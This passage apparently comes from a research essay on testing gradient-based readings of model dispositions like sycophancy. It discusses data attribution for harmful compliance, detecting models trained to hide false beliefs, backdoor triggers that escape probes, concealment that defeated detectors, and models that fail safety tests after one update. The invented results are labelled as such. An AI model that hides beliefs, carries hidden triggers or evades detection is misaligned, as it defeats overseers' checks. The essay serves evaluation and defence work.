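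A correlation across prompts within one model does not test whether the reading measures a disposition. It may only show which prompts are easy to shift, as Nadaf's forecast mostly did.

The reading fails if it predicts the margins on the probes but not the models' replies, or if it works only on the claims used to develop it. If the behaviour is rare, a low correlation may instead mean that the investigator sampled too few replies, so the investigator also needs to estimate the error in each rate.

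### A causal test

A reading can predict behaviour without being connected to the behaviour's cause. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) offers a good design for a causal test, although its reading came from activations rather than gradients.

The study used OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers published its training data and intermediate checkpoints. Preference training had made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests when the prompt also contained a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers ranked 378,000 preference pairs by how closely they matched this change, removed the top 30,000 and repeated the training. On 120 held-out prompts, the rate of harmful replies fell by 63%. Performance on tests of mathematics, instruction following and excessive refusal did not get worse.

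They also tried keeping the top pairs but swapping the preferred and rejected responses. This cut harmful replies by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics. Swapping is a useful addition because it keeps the amount of training data the same.

An investigator could test a fixed-probe gradient by removing the training examples whose gradients align best with the reading, then retraining the model. The reading fails this test if removing the same number of random examples reduces the behaviour just as much, or if the behaviour disappears only because the retrained model has become worse at everything.

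Another possible test is to move the weights a small step along the margin's gradient and measure the model's free replies to new prompts. The investigator should compare the effect with that of an equally long step along the gradient for an unrelated sentence. The margin itself can't be the outcome, because a step of η∇M raises it by about η‖∇M‖² whatever the model's dispositions. Success would show only that moving the weights in this direction can produce the behaviour. To test whether the direction explains a difference between two models, the investigator could move one model's weights back along it and check whether the behaviour returns to the other model's level.

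### What the backward pass adds

The loss, the margin and the gradient at the output head can all be computed from a forward pass alone. Gradients for earlier layers also depend on the weights of later layers, but this extra information may be unrelated to the trait.

A fair test compares two predictions of each model's behaviour, one from the margins alone and one from the margins and gradients together. The test needs models that were not used to fit the predictors, because otherwise overfitting favours the predictor that includes the gradients.

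Direct evidence on this question is limited. Drechsel and Herbold found that activations detected concepts better than gradients did, while GRIFT's gradients detected reward hacking better than hidden states did. GRIFT used the model's own text, and neither study measured a disposition across differently trained models. Other methods provide a useful standard, but most have not been compared directly with gradients.

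Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the logits, or raw token scores, of a fine-tuned model and its base model:

1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, subtract the base model's logit for every token from the fine-tuned model's logit.
3. Record the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
4. Rank the tokens by how often they appear in these lists.

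Diff Mining was tested on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score answers during training. Although the Llama model had also been trained to hide these beliefs, Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of them. "Kotlin", a programming language, appeared in 14.9% of the lists and "chocolate" in 12.5%. A token chosen at random from the vocabulary of 100,000 would appear in 0.1% of the lists.

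The word "chocolate" indicates the subject of a belief but not its content, which was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. The results also depended on the text. Multilingual text produced colours, which matched a belief about Spanish answers, and mathematics problems produced "odds", which matched a belief about probabilities.

Minder and colleagues used activations instead. They ran both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each position. They then translated these differences into words. They also added the differences to the activations while the model wrote, to see how its text changed. They tested 33 fine-tuned models, based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A language model agent with access to the results did more than twice as well as agents that could only chat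 with the models at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

Kocher and colleagues compared the two methods on models trained on false facts about baking. Diff Mining found more relevant words at every mixture they tried, from baking documents alone to a mix with twice as much ordinary text. Neither study included a gradient method, so the comparison with fixed probes is indirect. These methods also search for an unknown change, while a fixed probe tests for a chosen behaviour. Still, if an ordinary forward pass on unrelated text can identify a narrowly fine-tuned model, then separating such models with a gradient does not show that gradients have any special advantage.

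Goodfire compared activations with gradients, but as ways to rank training data. For the activation method, the probe was the average difference in activations between compliant and refusing replies to 150 prompts. Goodfire computed a similar vector for each training pair by subtracting the rejected response's activations from the preferred response's, then ranked the pairs by their cosine similarity to the probe. The gradient method was LESS, adapted to preference training.

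| Method | Cost of ranking the data |
|---|---|
| Activation probe | 12 GPU-hours, about $30 |
| LESS | 128 GPU-hours, about $320 |
| Language model judge | $500 |

Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful replies more than removing those chosen by LESS or the judge. But at the smallest number of removals tested, both did better than the probe. The cost figures also leave out building the probe. To find suitable prompts, the researchers sampled 100 replies from each of two models to each of 8,000 prompts, with and without a formatting instruction, for a total of 3.2 million replies.

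The result is a good reason to try activations first when tracing a known behaviour to training data. It is less relevant to fixed-probe readings, which compare models on the same text rather than training examples on one model.

### Same outputs, different gradients

A gradient can change even when the model's behaviour stays exactly the same. For example, a small network might compute W₂ · ReLU(W₁x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying W₁ by 10 and W₂ by 1/10 leaves every output unchanged, because ReLU(10z) = 10 ReLU(z) and the factors cancel.

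The gradients change because the loss now depends less strongly on each entry of W₁ and more strongly on each entry of W₂. The chain rule divides the gradient for the first layer by 10 and multiplies the gradient for the second by 10:

| Network | Norm, first layer | Norm, second layer | Norm, both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rescaled | 0.3 | 40 | 40 |

The direction of the full gradient changes too. The cosine between the old and new gradients is

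(3 × 0.3 + 4 × 40) / (5 × 40) ≈ 0.80

An investigator could mistake this for evidence of a different disposition. Scaling each layer's gradient to length one would solve the problem here, because the gradient's direction within each layer has not changed. It would not help if each hidden unit had its own scale factor, because the directions within layers would then change too.

Many language models have gated layers that allow similar rescaling. The problem is probably small among copies fine-tuned from one base model, which start with the same scaling, but it can be serious for unrelated models. The inner product of a gradient and a weight difference is safer. If rescaling makes a layer's weights 10 times as large, it also makes their differences 10 times as large and the gradient a tenth as large, so the product is unchanged.

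### Responses to further training

A plain gradient step of size η on the probe would lower the loss of the original network in the example by about 25η and that of the rescaled network by about 1,600η, or 64 times as much. The gradient can therefore contain information about how a model would respond to training, even when the model's present outputs lack that information.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that, under standard assumptions, no test of a model's outputs can guarantee that the model will stay aligned after an update, even with unlimited queries. In experiments, they produced language models that passed common tests of safety, privacy and honesty but failed them after a single training step on harmless data.

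The best theoretical reason to compute gradients in addition to outputs is that an investigator can use them, with the first-order rule, to predict whether a planned update will make a harmful response more likely. However, Bakman and colleagues do not show that a gradient fingerprint would have identified their models. The prediction is also reliable only for small changes, so it could miss a sudden failure. Running the update on a copy of the model and testing its replies would be a more direct check.

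A model's tendency to become harmful after further training is different from its tendency to give harmful answers now. A reading meant to measure the tendency to become harmful should predict the model's replies after further training, and it may correctly differ between models that currently behave alike.

### Ancestry

If most of the sycophantic models in a study come from one family, a classifier can succeed by recognising that family. Suppose nine of ten models in family A are sycophantic but only one of ten in family B. A classifier that labels every A model sycophantic and every B model not sycophantic will be right 90% of the time without measuring sycophancy. If half the models in each family were sycophantic, its accuracy would fall to 50%.

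Several methods are designed to identify a model's family from its gradients. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (Wu, Zhao and Wang, 2025) introduced TensorGuard, which feeds random noise into individual layers instead of using a prompt and response. It differentiates the norm of a layer's output, ‖Wx‖, with respect to that layer's weights W.

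TensorGuard summarises the gradients in statistics such as their mean, spread and norm. It clustered models by these statistics and matched 47 of 50 fine-tuned models (94%) to the correct base model out of eight. Accuracy fell to 54% when the clustering started from random centres instead of from the known base models.

Much of this success may come from architecture. The 16 numbers in each fingerprint include the model's parameter count and number of layers, and all eight base models differ in size. The gradient norms may add little. In Wu and colleagues' formula, the gradient is the outer product of the noise x and an output vector scaled to length one, so its norm is ‖x‖, which depends on the width of the layer but not on the values of its weights.

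*Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ZeroPrint, which estimates the derivative of a model's output with respect to its input rather than its parameters. ZeroPrint replaces words in a prompt with similar ones, converts the prompts and the model's replies to numerical representations, and uses regression to estimate how changes in the prompt affect the meaning of the reply. It works from the model's own replies and needs no backward pass or access to the weights.

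Shao and colleagues tested ZeroPrint on 149 models derived from seven base models. It distinguished related from unrelated pairs with an AUC of 0.720, compared with 0.896 for REEF, which compares internal activations. The ZeroPrint and TensorGuard results show that derivatives can at least partly reveal a model's family. They don't show how strongly ancestry affects fixed-probe gradients, because neither method uses a fixed response.

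To control for ancestry, an investigator should train sycophantic and honest copies of every base model and compare each copy with its own base. The investigator should then test the classifier on a model family left out of its training data. This requires a measure that is comparable across architectures, such as the similarities among a model's own gradients. If the reading works in one family but not another, it may still be useful in the first, but it is not a general measure of sycophancy.

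### Triggers missing from the probes

A disposition may appear only in conditions that the probe set does not include, and gradients can then fail to detect it. For example, a backdoor might depend on a ReLU unit that is active only when the trigger is present. Without the trigger, the unit outputs zero. The gradient for its outgoing weights is proportional to this output, so it is zero too. The gradient for its incoming weights is also zero, because a tiny change to them leaves the unit inactive. Both gradients would be zero on probes without the trigger, whatever the unit does when the trigger appears.

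In real models, training on a triggered behaviour can also affect responses to ordinary text. One model in the study by Petrowitsch and colleagues mentioned whales in 94% of its replies when the prompt contained the trigger and in none when it didn't, yet Diff Mining still ranked a whale-related word first on ordinary text. But when the researchers trained models to leave less of a trace, Diff Mining no longer detected any of the backdoors it had previously found, and no method in the study withstood all attempts at concealment. The researchers did not test gradient fingerprints.

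Triggers can also arise unintentionally. OLMo 2 7B refused plain harmful requests both before and after preference training. Training changed its refusals only when the prompt included a formatting instruction. An investigator whose probes lacked such instructions could have concluded that preference training had no effect on refusals.

Varying the probes helps detect dispositions with broad triggers. If a disposition appears for 1% of topics, 40 claims on randomly chosen topics have a 33% chance of including at least one of those topics. The same claims would almost certainly miss a disposition triggered by a secret password. A low reading therefore supports a claim only about the conditions tested, such as everyday factual questions without a system prompt.

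An investigator who suspects a particular trigger can place it before the same probes and recompute the gradients. This test also needs a control model trained on the trigger with normal answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues designed a method to find triggers, and for three of the five backdoors it ranked the trigger near the top in both the backdoored models and the controls. Both kinds of model had learned to recognise the trigger, but only the backdoored ones had learned to misbehave after it.

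### A verdict on an invented reading

The following models and results are invented. An investigator trains 30 copies of two base models from different families, using training data with five different proportions of sycophantic answers and three random seeds per proportion for each base model. The investigator also trains other copies to be enthusiastic or brief. The reading measures how far the margin's gradient has moved from the base model's in the direction typical of sycophantic copies. It is scaled so that 0 is the base model and 1 is the average for copies trained only on sycophantic answers.

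| Test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| New wording | Correlation of 0.74 with the original wordings |
| Known degrees | Average readings of 0.02, 0.31, 0.52, 0.78 and 1.00, in order of the sycophantic share |
| Other traits | 0.05 for brief models, 0.58 for enthusiastic ones |
| Free replies | Correlation of 0.79 with the rate of agreement on new prompts; 0.77 and 0.74 within the two families |
| Causal test | Agreement falls from 40% to 22% after removing the training examples the reading ranks highest, and to 39% after removing random ones |

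The reading is repeatable, varies with the amount of sycophantic data and works within both families. But it fails the specificity test, because a reading of 0.58 could come from a model trained partly on sycophantic answers or from one that is merely enthusiastic. The causal test does not show whether the reading measures sycophancy or enthusiasm, because many of the removed examples may have been both.

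The investigator then checks the margin, which needs only forward passes. The margin correlates at 0.83 with the rate of agreement, slightly better than the gradient reading does. The margin and the gradient reading correlate at 0.90 with each other. Together, the two correlate at 0.84 with the rate of agreement, so adding the gradient reading raises the share of variation explained from 69% to 70%. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the margin also puts the enthusiastic models at only 0.12.

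The margin is therefore the better measure of agreement in this example. The gradient may still help to find training examples that encourage agreement, but the investigator should not call an unfamiliar model sycophantic based on its gradient reading. The investigator could try to fix the reading by subtracting the direction that enthusiastic training produces, but would then need to test the revised reading on new claims and newly trained models, because the old ones were used to decide what to change.
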